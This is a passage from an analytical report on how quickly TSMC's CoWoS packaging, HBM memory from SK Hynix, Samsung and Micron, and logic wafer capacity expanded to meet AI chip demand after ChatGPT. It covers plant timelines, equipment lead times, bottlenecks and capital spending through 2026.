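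The longest estimates of the decision lag and the implementation lag can't both be right, because a later decision leaves less time for implementation. Doubling capacity took 14 to 20 months if TSMC committed in late April, or 11 to 17 months if it committed in late July. Either way, implementation took more than half of the total time. An immediate decision in April would have saved at most three months.

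TSMC might recognize another surge in demand sooner. By October 2025 it was getting news of demand from its own customers and also talking directly to their customers about how they planned to use AI, which Wei called a big difference from the past. These conversations don't shorten the delivery time for machines, however.

### Why the shortage outlasted the forecast

In July 2023 Wei expected some easing by about the end of 2024. Liu's estimate in September was about March 2025. But in October 2025 Wei described capacity as "very tight" and said TSMC was trying to narrow the gap between demand and supply. The forecast was cautious, and supply may have eased for some customers for a while, but the shortage didn't end when TSMC expected.

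TSMC delivered the capacity it had promised, so the error was about demand. If TSMC was meeting 80% of its customers' needs in September 2023, those needs were 1.25 times its supply. For the shortage to continue after supply doubled, needs must have grown by more than 60%. For it to continue after a second doubling, they must have more than tripled from their September 2023 level. These figures treat September 2023 as the starting point for both doublings and take customers' stated needs at face value. If customers were ordering more than they needed in 2023, their real needs grew even faster.

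In April 2024 TSMC still hoped to serve its customers better in 2025. But demand kept rising, and in October 2025 Wei said it was stronger than the company had thought three months earlier. By then capacity at the logic fabs was also very tight, so more packaging lines alone would not have ended the shortage.

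## The buildings that housed the new packaging lines

TSMC could get new CoWoS lines running within about a year of ordering the machines because it already had a building for them. It had started its largest packaging plant, in Zhunan, in 2020, and opened it on 8 June 2023, seven weeks after telling analysts about the request for a big increase in capacity. The plant's clean room is larger than those of all TSMC's other advanced packaging plants combined, according to TSMC (2023). The plant, which TSMC decided to build more than two years before ChatGPT, therefore more than doubled its packaging floor space just as it began to need more.

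The other sites came later. Months after ChatGPT are in brackets.

| Site | Decision or purchase | Start of construction | Start of tool installation | First output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhunan | 2020 or earlier | 2020 | No public date | Opened 8 June 2023 (6.3) |
| Tongluo | 25 July 2023 (7.8) | None reported | None reported | Planned for 2027 |
| Chiayi | 18 March 2024 (15.6) | May 2024 (17 to 18) | December 2025 (36 to 37) | By 12 July 2026 (43.4), disputed |
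| Former Innolux plant, Tainan | 15 August 2024 (20.5) | Existing building | April 2025 (28 to 29) | Planned for late 2025, unconfirmed |

TSMC confirmed the Zhunan dates, the Tongluo announcement, the Innolux purchase and the start of tool installation at Chiayi. The other dates come from officials and press reports.

### Where TSMC put the machines of 2024 and 2025

Before the boom, TSMC's main CoWoS site was Longtan, which also handled InFO, a packaging method used mostly for phone processors. TSMC moved some InFO work to Tainan, but Longtan was still short of space, so Zhunan became the main site for new CoWoS lines, according to TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023). TSMC also added machines at a Taichung plant for mounting finished packages on substrates and planned to add chip bonding there in 2024. TrendForce (2024) reported that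 Longtan was full by May 2024. A month later, suppliers were delivering packaging tools to Zhunan, Taichung and Tainan but didn't expect to ship any to Chiayi until the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce.

All the capacity TSMC added in 2024 therefore seems to have gone into existing plants. It is less clear where the 2025 capacity went, because TSMC was extending two of those plants. A second building at Zhunan received its occupancy permit on 3 December 2024, and an extension at Taichung was due to start in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). TSMC may have begun either project before or after ChatGPT's release. The Taichung extension probably added little in 2025, since TSMC was expected to finish and equip it only by the end of 2026, according to UDN's *台積電集團傳再蓋封測廠…前進中科二林園區 矽品也提出第五廠計畫* (June 2026).

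TSMC doesn't publish output by site, but outside estimates of its total capacity give a lower limit for the share of output that came from older buildings. TrendForce reported that equipment suppliers expected CoWoS capacity of 12,000 to 14,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Investors put it at 35,000 in 2024 and projected 70,000 for the end of 2025. If capacity grew evenly from 13,000 at the end of 2023 to 35,000 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, and every line ran full, average output would have exceeded the end-2023 level by 11,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 39,500 in 2025.

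The machines TSMC added in 2024 account for all of the first increase and 22,000 of the second. So even if every machine it added in 2025 went into a building begun after ChatGPT, older buildings supplied about 65% of the added output over the two years. The true share was probably much higher, because TSMC estimated that Zhunan could process more than a million wafers a year using several packaging methods, or about 83,000 a month, although that figure may include the second building. The 65% minimum would also rise if TSMC added less capacity in 2025 than investors projected.

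### From Tongluo to Chiayi

TSMC announced its first new packaging site of the boom on 25 July 2023, five days after it promised to double CoWoS capacity. According to the Taipei Times (2023), it planned to spend NT$90 billion ($2.9 billion) at Tongluo, where it had permission to lease land. TSMC gave no opening date, but TechNode's *TSMC to invest $2.88 billion in new AI chip plant* (2023) reported that the company would finish the building by the end of 2026 and start mass production in 2027. At the time, TSMC expected the CoWoS shortage to ease around the end of 2024, so the plant would have come too late to relieve it even if it opened on schedule.

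By November, TSMC had suspended the Tongluo project, according to equipment-company sources cited by DIGITIMES. In December it was considering Chiayi and Yunlin for its next packaging plant, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 7th Advanced Packaging and Testing Plant* (2023). The suspension isn't certain, because in March 2024 Asia Business Daily's *TSMC to Establish Two Advanced Packaging Plants in Southwestern Taiwan* still reported that construction at Tongluo would start at the end of that year and mass production in the third quarter of 2027.

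Taiwan's vice premier announced two plants at Chiayi that same month, with construction of the first to begin in May, according to Wang's *TSMC to build two chip packaging fabs in Chiayi*. TSMC therefore broke ground about ten months after the Tongluo announcement. The change of site may not have delayed construction, because on the schedule in Asia Business Daily, work at Tongluo would have started about seven months later than it did at Chiayi.

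A heritage review committee halted construction of the first Chiayi plant almost as soon as it began, after builders found suspected archaeological ruins in late May 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). TSMC responded by starting to prepare for the second plant (TrendForce, *TSMC Halts Chia-Yi Plant Construction Due to Relic Found*, 2024). The authorities later let both plants go ahead (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC allowed to proceed with building CoWoS facility after archeological discovery*).

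Accounts disagree on how much the find delayed construction. In November 2024 the county magistrate said that it would not delay tool installation, then planned for the third quarter of 2025, according to TVBS News' *Chiayi magistrate confirms no delays for TSMC project* (2024). But TrendForce (2025) relayed a press report that the find had held back the first plant, which would start mass production in 2027, while the second would start in 2026. TSMC's own account is closer to the magistrate's. In January 2026 it told reporters that tool installation in the first-phase building had begun in December, according to UDN's *蔗田轉為矽田 嘉義七廠將成台積電最大先進封測廠區*. The find probably delayed one building by somewhere between nothing and about a year, and the site as a whole by less, because TSMC could work on the other building in the meantime.

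In March 2025, TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC had brought tool installation at Chiayi forward from the end of the year to August. Two safety incidents then reportedly stopped work, and suppliers heard that installation had slipped to the fourth quarter (TrendForce, 2025, *TSMC Reportedly Delays Equipment Move-In at AP7 Advanced Packaging Facility*). Heavy rain also interrupted construction on 28 July (Chen and Chen, 2025, *TSMC issues official response regarding heavy rain floods at Chiayi AP7 plant*). Installation began in December, four months after the August target but roughly in line with the earlier end-of-year schedule.

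On 12 July 2026 Taiwan's science minister said that one Chiayi plant was in mass production and the second would follow soon, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026). Taiwan News reported that both were still installing equipment and would start mass production in 2027. The minister's account is probably the better one, because he was speaking at a groundbreaking ceremony for the site's next phase. If he was right, the first output came within about 26 months of groundbreaking, well ahead of the originally planned 2028. That output may not have been CoWoS, since TSMC's early priority at Chiayi was SoIC, which stacks dies directly on each other. Whichever report is right, Chiayi added nothing to supply in 2024 or 2025.

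### The former display factory in Tainan

On 15 August 2024 TSMC told the Taiwan Stock Exchange that it would buy a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux for NT$17.14 billion ($531 million), according to the Taipei Times (2024). The factory had been idle for more than seven months, since Innolux closed its production line there at the end of 2023, according to TrendForce's *Innolux Sells 5.5G Factory in Tainan, Continuing Its Path Toward Transformation* (2024). TSMC couldn't have taken over the building in the spring of 2023, because Innolux was still using it.

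Buying an existing factory can save years because it already has a building, power, water, drainage and many of its permits. TSMC wanted to avoid the long environmental assessment that a new plant would need, according to Digital Watch's *TSMC secures key facility for AI server demand*. When TSMC applied to build at an expanded Longtan science park, officials estimated that the land would not be available until about 2029, according to UDN's May 2026 article *台積電重返龍潭園區 供應鏈透露將鎖定CoPoS先進封裝*. The expansion still needed government approval, a two-stage environmental assessment and the purchase of the land.

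A display factory handles large sheets of glass, so TSMC still had to adapt the interior for wafers and connect power, gas and drainage where the new machines needed them. It also had to order, install and qualify those machines. TSMC planned to begin installing about 2,000 of them in April 2025 and finish by the end of the year, according to TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant*. On that plan, installation would begin about eight months after the purchase and take about another eight months.

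TSMC inaugurated its AP8 plant on 2 April 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025), but the plant was only beginning to install its machines and wasn't yet packaging chips for customers. In September 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024) had given the second half of 2025 as the start of production, and by December small-scale production was expected by the end of 2025. It isn't clear that TSMC met that date. In January 2026 it still spoke of packaging capacity it would build there, and in May UDN described the conversion as under way. Part of the plant could have started production while work continued elsewhere.

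### Three routes to a working line

| Route | Months from decision to first output | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tools in an existing clean room | 7 to 13 | Delivery, installation and qualification times |
| Converted factory | 10.5 to 16.5 planned, possibly more than 20 | Former Innolux plant, from purchase |
| New building | About 28, or 33 to 45 if production starts in 2027 | Chiayi, from announcement |

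In an existing clean room, the wait for machines mostly determines when production starts. For a new building, TSMC can order the machines during construction, so the construction time determines the start. Converting an existing plant falls between the two, but how much time it saves over new construction is uncertain. If the Tainan plant started in the second half of 2025 as planned, conversion was 11 to 17 months faster than building at Chiayi. If it had produced nothing by early May 2026, conversion was at most about seven months faster.

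New packaging plants did become faster to build. In September 2024 Jun He, a TSMC vice president, said that the company now needed one and a half to two years to build an advanced packaging plant, down from three to five, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand* (2024). The Zhunan plant took 29 to 41 months from the start of construction to its opening, depending on when in 2020 work began. The Chiayi plant took 18 to 20 months to reach tool installation, which matches Jun He's claim if he was counting only construction.

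A building begun on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT would have had its first output in early 2025 if it had taken as long as Chiayi, or opened between spring 2025 and spring 2026 if it had taken as long as Zhunan. TSMC's large expansion in 2024 therefore depended on space it already had.

### Work sent to other firms

Outside packaging firms could help sooner because they had working plants too. TrendForce reported that TSMC was already bringing in outside firms for testing in September 2023. None of the machines TSMC had ordered that May was likely to be producing yet. By March 2024 TSMC was reportedly sending part of its CoWoS production and final testing to the Taiwanese packaging company ASE and others, according to LJ Device's *TSMCが台湾で先進パッケージング工場の新設を計画、日本にも設置検討か*. So ASE probably added output well before any of TSMC's new sites did, and perhaps about as early as TSMC's first new lines.

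How much these firms added is unknown. Since the slowest step limits output, a firm that only mounted packages on substrates would have increased output only if TSMC was short of mounting capacity. TSMC prioritized mounting when it expanded in Taichung in 2023, which suggests that mounting capacity was short then.

ASE also needed more space. By June 2026 its subsidiary SPIL had two new plants in production at Erlin, in central Taiwan, and had agreed to buy factories in Tainan from the display maker HannStar and another company, according to UDN.

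Amkor, an American packaging company, could not help as quickly in Arizona. In October 2024 TSMC announced that it would buy packaging and testing services from a plant that Amkor was still planning there. In December 2025 TrendForce expected production to start in 2028.

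## High-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

Each package from a CoWoS line also contains several stacks of HBM, so TSMC's new lines would have been of little use without more memory. TrendForce estimated that SK Hynix had about 50% of the HBM market in 2022, Samsung 40% and the American company Micron 10%, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Concall] SK Hynix's H2 Performance Depends on HBM and DDR5 (Comprehensive)*. HBM orders surged at the two Korean firms in February 2023, but by April all three companies had announced cuts in memory output, as ZDNet's *SK Hynix expects memory chip market to begin recovering in second half* reported.

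### Why idle wafer capacity didn't help

HBM starts out like ordinary DRAM, as memory circuits on a silicon wafer. The maker then adds copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs), stacks the thinned dies, usually eight or twelve high, and seals them together. SK Hynix does this with a process called MR-MUF, in which it injects a liquid protective material between the chips (SK Hynix, 2026).

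One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so makers test the dies before stacking them and test the stack afterwards. If each layer had a 98% chance of staying undamaged, 85% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 78% of twelve-layer ones.

HBM also uses a lot of wafers. TrendForce (2024) estimated that an HBM die is 35 to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, and that its yield is 20 to 30% lower. By those estimates, HBM needs about 1.7 to 2.1 times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same amount of working memory. SK Hynix said in a notice carried by TechPowerUp that HBM needs at least twice as much production capacity.

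A maker with idle wafer capacity may still be unable to produce more HBM, because machines for ordinary DRAM can't do most of the TSV and stacking work. For example, a maker might be able to process 100,000 wafers a month, use 70,000 for ordinary memory and have the equipment to put TSVs in 10,000. If customers order HBM that needs 20,000 wafers a month, the maker can deliver only half of it, even though 20,000 wafers of monthly capacity sit idle.

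Some of the idle capacity was also the wrong kind. SK Hynix had cut mostly older and low-margin products. It needed more capacity on a DRAM process called 1z to make more HBM3, and on the newer 1b process to make HBM3E, the next version, according to the July 2023 call in Alpha Spread's *Earnings Call Transcript*. In October it said it would need its unused equipment for the move to newer processes, so the idle machines did eventually help. TSV lines were the harder limit in 2023, because makers had to wait 9 to 12 months for new ones.

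### SK Hynix: less money, more of it for HBM

SK Hynix noticed the new demand early. On 1 February 2023 its finance chief, Kim Woohyun, mentioned apparent signs of demand for AI server memory, according to Yole Group. The company still planned to cut its investment to less than half of the 19 trillion won it had spent in 2022, though it would keep spending on HBM3. Two weeks later its vice chairman, Park Jung-ho, predicted huge demand from ChatGPT and hinted that the cut might be smaller (Jeong, 2023, *SK Hynix may not slash chipmaking investment in 2023*). But in July the company still expected to spend at least 50% less than in 2022.

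In its April results, SK Hynix (2023) promised only to maintain its investment in AI memory. By the July call, it was cutting other projects to pay for HBM and trying to get equipment delivered faster, so it probably decided to expand between April and July.

| Date | Months after ChatGPT | SK Hynix's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February 2023 | 2.1 | Signs of AI server demand, total investment to fall by more than half |
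| 26 April 2023 | 4.8 | ChatGPT named as a source of demand, AI memory spending maintained |
| 26 July 2023 | 7.8 | Investment moved from other products to HBM |
| 26 October 2023 | 10.8 | HBM3 and HBM3E capacity for 2024 sold out |
| 25 January 2024 | 13.8 | HBM capacity to about double in 2024 |
| 24 April 2024 | 16.8 | Board approves the M15X plant for DRAM |
| 2 May 2024 | 17.1 | HBM for 2025 almost sold out |
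| 24 October 2024 | 22.8 | Unable to meet all the extra demand for 2025 |

Graphics memory, the category in which SK Hynix counts HBM, rose from 10% of the company's DRAM sales in the last quarter of 2022 to more than 20% in the second quarter of 2023. A TSV machine ordered on the day of ChatGPT's release would not have been ready until about September 2023, so this growth came from existing lines, stock or machines ordered before the release. Falling prices for ordinary DRAM also contributed to the increase in share.

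Managers had reasons to hesitate about buying more. On the July call, an analyst asked whether cloud companies might finish building by mid-2024 and then stop ordering. SK Hynix couldn't rule this out, but it expected any gap to be short because the companies were investing at different times. Two weeks later, TrendForce warned in *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar* that buyers might be inflating their orders and that makers could have a surplus.

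SK Hynix was also short of money. It had operating losses of about 8.1 trillion won in the first nine months of 2023, and at the end of September it had 31.6 trillion won of debt and 8.5 trillion won of cash. On its October earnings call, according to Alpha Spread's *Earnings Call Transcript*, the company said it had sold all of its HBM capacity for 2024 and was still getting requests for more, but would keep that year's increase in investment to a minimum. With healthier finances, it might have ordered more machines that autumn.

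In January 2024 SK Hynix said it would double its TSV capacity that year, according to Daum's *SK hynix to double HBM investment as AI chip demand grows*. Machines ordered that month would have been ready between October 2024 and January 2025, so the company must have ordered many of the machines for this expansion in 2023.

In the second quarter of 2024, SK Hynix's HBM sales rose 80% from the previous quarter and were more than 3.5 times those of a year earlier, according to Daum's *SK hynix profit surges in Q2 on robust sales of HBM*. TrendForce had expected most of the industry's new HBM capacity to be ready by then, so the timing suggests that the expansion contributed to the increase. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices, since SK Hynix had started mass production of the more expensive HBM3E in March. If the new lines came into use that quarter, they took 8 to 14 months from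 the decision to expand.

### The M15X plant

SK Hynix took much longer to commit to a new building than to new machines. It began building M15X, an extension of its M15 plant in Cheongju, in October 2022 but suspended the work in April 2023 because of the downturn, according to The Korea Times (2024). SK Hynix named ChatGPT as a source of demand that same month.

A year later, on 24 April 2024, SK Hynix's board approved 5.3 trillion won to finish M15X and changed its purpose from NAND, the memory used for storage, to DRAM. The company planned to resume construction at the end of that month and finish in November 2025. On 25 April it told analysts that it needed more clean-room space to keep up with AI memory demand, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Concall] SK Hynix "M15X to Open by End of 2025*. M15X suited HBM because M15, next door, already housed a growing number of TSV lines.

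The planned completion date was 19 months after the board's decision and 35 to 36 months after ChatGPT's release. This was fast for a fab, partly because workers had already finished the excavation for the NAND plant, as KED Global reported. But HBM takes more than two quarters to make, so wafers started in November 2025 would not have become finished stacks before about May 2026. If SK Hynix had restarted construction in July 2023, when it was moving its investment to HBM, it would have had the building about nine months earlier on the same schedule.

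### Samsung and Micron: equipment and approval

Nvidia tests whether a maker's HBM works well enough with its chip before using it in an accelerator. Even a maker with the right machines therefore can't sell to Nvidia, the largest buyer, until its memory passes. SK Hynix avoided this problem in 2023 because it was already supplying HBM3 for the H100. It sent customers HBM3E samples in August 2023 and started mass production in March 2024. Those seven months overlapped with the wait for equipment, so approval probably added little to its total delay.

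Samsung was about as quick as SK Hynix to expand. On 27 July 2023 it said it would at least double its HBM capacity in 2024 and had orders for about twice its 2022 volume, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Concall] Samsung Electronics "HBM3 Shipment Begins... Doubling Capacity Next Year*. It had also begun shipping HBM3. TrendForce noted two weeks later that Samsung was concentrating on orders from cloud companies that design their own chips, so these shipments don't show that Nvidia had approved the product.

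TrendForce expected Samsung and SK Hynix to have similar shares of the HBM market in 2023 or 2024. But *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (Lee, 2026) cites a KB Securities estimate that Samsung's share was only about 16% in 2025. A lack of equipment does not explain this well. Samsung's HBM capacity was about 170,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026, while TrendForce had expected the whole industry to have about 250,000 at the end of 2024. Even if the industry had doubled its capacity during 2025, Samsung would have had about a third of it. Low yields or trouble getting Nvidia's approval fit the evidence better, since either would have kept Samsung's sales low despite its large capacity.

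Samsung did better with HBM4, the generation after HBM3E. It began mass production and shipments to Nvidia on 12 February 2026, according to *Samsung races ahead of SK hynix with HBM4 rollout to Nvidia* (Lee, 2026). SK Hynix reportedly began volume shipments of its twelve-layer HBM4 to Nvidia only at the end of June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*). Samsung's first HBM4 shipments came 30.5 months after it announced its first HBM3 shipments. That is an upper limit on its wait for Nvidia's approval, because Samsung was probably selling Nvidia older HBM in the meantime. Nvidia was already Samsung's top client in January 2026, before it shipped HBM4.

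Micron had noticed the demand by March 2023, when its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that an AI server contains eight times as much DRAM as an ordinary one, according to Asia Business Daily's *Opportunity Created by ChatGPT... New Spark Revives Semiconductor Industry*. But Micron was concentrating on developing HBM3E and had no HBM3 in mass production, so extra TSV machines would have helped it little then. In April 2023 TrendForce expected both Micron and Samsung to start mass production around the end of that year or in early 2024, TechPowerUp reported.

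| Stage | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition lag | 2.1 to 2.5 months | 2.5 months | At most 3 to 4 months |
| Decision lag | 2.3 to 5.7 months | At most 5.4 months | Not established |
| New equipment, from decision | 8 to 14 months | 9 to 12 months, by the industry estimate | Not established |
| First current-generation HBM, from ChatGPT | Already in production | 7.9 months (HBM3) | 12 to 16 months expected |
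| Approval by Nvidia | Little or no added delay | Up to 30.5 months after first HBM3 shipments | Not established |

SK Hynix's longest stage was therefore the wait for equipment. Samsung's was probably getting a product that Nvidia would buy in large volumes, and Micron's first obstacle was developing such a product.

### Whether memory or packaging was the tighter limit

Memory doesn't seem to have been the main limit on AI chip supply in the first half of 2023. The memory in an H100 sold by 30 July had to start production at least 30 weeks earlier, by about 1 January. HBM makers therefore couldn't have made it in response to February's surge in orders. Nvidia still more than doubled its data-centre sales in the quarter to July, so it must have had enough HBM in stock or already in production. This is plausible because HBM supply was sufficient in 2022, according to TrendForce.

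Later in 2023, packaging was probably in shorter supply than HBM. In September TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' packaging needs, while TrendForce estimated that HBM supply for the year was only 2.4% below demand. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because TSMC's customers may have exaggerated their needs and the HBM figure includes older generations that the H100 couldn't use. HBM3 was probably scarcer than HBM as a whole, since SK Hynix was the only company mass-producing it in the spring.

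SK Hynix's HBM inventory fell in the second quarter of 2023, which is evidence that packaging was not the only limit, since unused HBM might otherwise have piled up. In October the company also said that supply was too tight for customers to build up stocks of AI memory. Its statements that HBM was sold out are weaker evidence. SK Hynix said in July that it plans HBM with its customers long in advance, almost like contract work, and that firms along the supply chain agree on capacity beforehand. A memory maker could therefore sell its whole output for 2024 to customers who had ordered only as much as TSMC could package.

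Judging by growth rates, packaging seems to have stayed tighter than HBM supply at first in 2024. In March TrendForce expected HBM supply to grow by about 260% that year, to 3.6 times its 2023 level, up from the 105% growth it had forecast the previous August. TSMC somewhat more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024. If packaging output exactly doubled, each package would have needed 80% more memory to use all the HBM. Newer accelerators did carry more memory, but Nvidia was still selling many H100s. However, TrendForce's figure was a forecast, and it included Samsung's output whether or not Nvidia could use it.

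By October 2024 there was stronger evidence that memory was limiting AI chip supply. SK Hynix said it had invested enough to meet the demand it had secured for 2025 but couldn't meet all the demand customers had added since, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Concall] SK Hynix "Reducing Legacy Processes and Focusing on HBM3E*. It was converting lines that made HBM3 and DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory, to make more HBM3E.

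It isn't clear whether memory or TSMC's capacity was the tighter limit in 2025. SK Hynix had sold almost all of its 2025 HBM by May 2024, according to TechPowerUp's *SK hynix CEO Says HBM from 2025 Production Almost Sold Out* (2024), and TSMC was still very short of both packaging and logic capacity in October 2025. More packaging alone would probably have raised accelerator output in 2023, but in 2025 it might have left Nvidia waiting for memory.

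### The shortage of ordinary memory

Making more HBM reduced the supply of ordinary DRAM because both need the same wafers, clean-room space and investment. TrendForce expected HBM to take about 14% of DRAM wafer capacity by the end of 2024. Moving 14% of a fixed number of wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM would cut ordinary DRAM output by 14%. Total DRAM output, including HBM, would fall by 6 to 7% because each HBM wafer holds less memory.

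In 2023 this did little harm because the makers had unsold stock and idle production lines. In October 2023, SK Hynix warned that the industry would take quite some time to return to its wafer capacity of late 2022, and it planned to spend mainly on newer processes instead of extra capacity. By April 2024, industry experts expected HBM production to reduce stocks of ordinary DRAM, according to SK Hynix's results in TechPowerUp.

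Lee reported that by January 2026 demand was surging for ordinary DRAM and NAND as well as HBM. In the first quarter of 2026 SK Hynix made an operating profit of 37.6 trillion won on sales of 52.6 trillion won, a margin of 72%, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix*. Three years earlier its operating margin had been minus 67%. The company said profit had risen partly because of higher DRAM and NAND prices, and that customers wanted more memory than it could supply.

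HBM was only one cause of this shortage. Customers also wanted more ordinary memory for their servers. NAND became scarce too, even though HBM doesn't use NAND wafers, but SK Hynix had also switched its M15X fab from NAND to DRAM. The 2023 cuts contributed as well, because a fab that SK Hynix or Samsung had started that year could have been adding supply by 2026.

Samsung's plans offer limited relief for buyers of ordinary memory. KB Securities expected Samsung to add about 60,000 wafers a month of DRAM capacity at its P4 plant by mid-2026. Samsung was also expected to raise its HBM output from 170,000 to 250,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. Unless it adds DRAM capacity elsewhere, that increase of 80,000 would use all of the new capacity and take another 20,000 wafers a month from ordinary memory. Its next plant, P5, broke ground in November 2025 and is due to start operating in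 2028.

SK Hynix's next large addition is at Yongin, south of Seoul, where it aims to finish the first clean room by February 2027 (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). The earlier target for completing the fab was May 2027. The company has reportedly begun ordering equipment for about 20,000 wafers a month (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab*), equal to 8% of the capacity that TrendForce expected the industry to devote to HBM at the end of 2024. Because HBM takes more than six months to make, the first stacks from Yongin are unlikely before the autumn of 2027.

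In June 2026, SK Hynix brought its schedule for the whole Yongin site forward by 12 years, but warned that building faster would still not meet the projected demand for AI memory (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

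## Logic wafers: spare capacity in 2023 and what followed

TSMC could make the logic dies for the first wave of AI orders because its other customers were buying fewer chips. On the July 2023 call, Wei reported a shortage in packaging but not in the front end, and TSMC's second-quarter results support this. Revenue fell 6.2% in dollars from the previous quarter, and gross margin fell mainly because TSMC used less of its capacity. Sales of smartphone chips dropped 9%, and even sales in high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, dropped 5%.

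AI was too small a part of TSMC's business to offset the 10% fall in revenue the company expected in 2023. If revenue was 100 in 2022, it would be 90 in 2023, including 5.4 from AI at its 6% share. AI sales would have had to nearly triple, to 15.4, to bring the total back to 100.

This comparison includes older processes that can't make an H100. Advanced processes (7 nanometres and below) brought in 53% of TSMC's wafer revenue, so AI's share of advanced production was probably around 11%. TSMC also seems to have had some spare capacity in the 5-nanometre family, which the H100 uses. It was using some of its 5-nanometre tools to help make 3-nanometre chips, which it would have had less reason to do if H100 orders had needed all of them.

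### Moving a line to other chips

Each chip design needs its own masks, but chips made on the same process go through largely the same machines. If phone companies cut their orders, TSMC can start wafers for AI accelerators in those slots almost immediately, and the finished wafers come out 14 to 20 weeks later. Suppose a line starts 10,000 wafers a month, 8,000 for phones and 2,000 for accelerators. If phone orders fall to 6,000, TSMC can double accelerator starts to 4,000 without buying more machines.

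Moving a line to a newer process takes longer. TSMC designs successive process generations to share many tools, so it can keep some machines when it converts a 5-nanometre line to 3 nanometres, but it has to add the machines that the old line lacks and qualify the new process. TSMC gives no standard time for this. If it has to order machines, and they take 10 to 12 months to arrive, the average during the 2022 shortage, and one to three months to install and qualify, a conversion takes 11 to 15 months. If TSMC already has the machines, it might take only a few months. Both estimates use the installation time assumed earlier for packaging lines, which is probably too short for a logic line.

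Converting a line also reduces capacity for the older process. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators use the 5-nanometre family, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3 nanometres, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Conversion can therefore help some accelerator designers at the expense of others.

TSMC's sales suggest that it can still get much more output from its existing fabs. Its 3-nanometre sales rose an estimated 58%, from about $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $12.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, before any of the new 3-nanometre fabs it announced in 2026 had opened. Sales from the 5-nanometre family rose about 8% over the same period, even though TSMC was converting some of its tools. These estimates apply each process's share of wafer revenue to total revenue. Higher prices probably account for part of both increases, and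 TSMC may also have been installing machines it had ordered earlier.

### How much of each input AI used

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes).

Epoch AI estimated the supply of logic wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer and adding an allowance for other manufacturers. It then estimated how many chips the four companies had sold or held in stock, and used die sizes and yields to work out how many wafers those chips needed. It counted logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip shipped, and packaging about eight weeks before, to allow for production time. Many of these inputs are guesses, so the 12% could be wrong by several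 percentage points, but it would still be far below 90%.

The difference matters when AI companies want to grow quickly. Suppose the four companies had wanted to double their output in 2025. They were using about 90 of every 100 units of packaging capacity, so total capacity would have had to rise to about 190 units. They were using only 12 of every 100 logic wafers, so total wafer output would have had to rise to 112. Alternatively, TSMC could have moved 12 of the other 88 wafers to AI, taking about one wafer in seven from its other customers.

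AI companies could also afford those wafers. Logic dies made up only 13 to 14% of spending on AI chip components in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%. If wafer prices had risen by half, component costs would have risen by only about 7%. Epoch AI concludes that logic limited supply less than packaging or memory did because AI designers could more easily outbid other buyers, although the fabs were already heavily used.

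AI companies' large share of an input doesn't prove that the input is scarce. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would use most of them even if there were plenty. The evidence of shortage comes from reports by suppliers and customers. Epoch AI also describes logic, packaging and memory as all tight since 2023. For the middle of that year, TSMC's falling sales and lower use of capacity are better evidence, and they point to spare logic capacity, though logic could have tightened later in 2023.

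### Capital spending from 2023 to 2026

TSMC did not raise its total budget when it said on its July 2023 call that it would double its packaging capacity. On the same call, Wendell Huang said he expected capital spending to level off over the next few years as the company began to benefit from earlier investments. TSMC had already included some AI growth in its long-term plans.

| Year | Capital budget | Actual spending |
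| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $32 billion to $36 billion, near the low end | About $60 billion in 2023 and 2024 combined |
| 2024 | $28 billion to $32 billion | Included above |
| 2025 | $38 billion to $42 billion, later narrowed to $40 billion to $42 billion | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 | $52 billion to $56 billion, raised to $60 billion to $64 billion in July | $40.6 billion in the first nine months |

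The combined figure for 2023 and 2024 is the $101 billion three-year total in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) minus the 2025 spending reported by TSMC (2026). The nine-month figure comes from Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

The first clear increase in TSMC's capital spending came with its 2025 budget. TSMC usually announces its budget in January, so the increase came 25 to 26 months after ChatGPT's release and about a year and a half after the packaging commitment. TSMC linked its 2025 spending to strong AI demand, but it was also preparing a new 2-nanometre process for both phones and AI. On the October 2025 call, an analyst said that TSMC's capital spending had grown only about 10% since its 2022 peak, while revenue had grown 50%. Much of the 2025 increase therefore only returned spending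 to its level before the slump.

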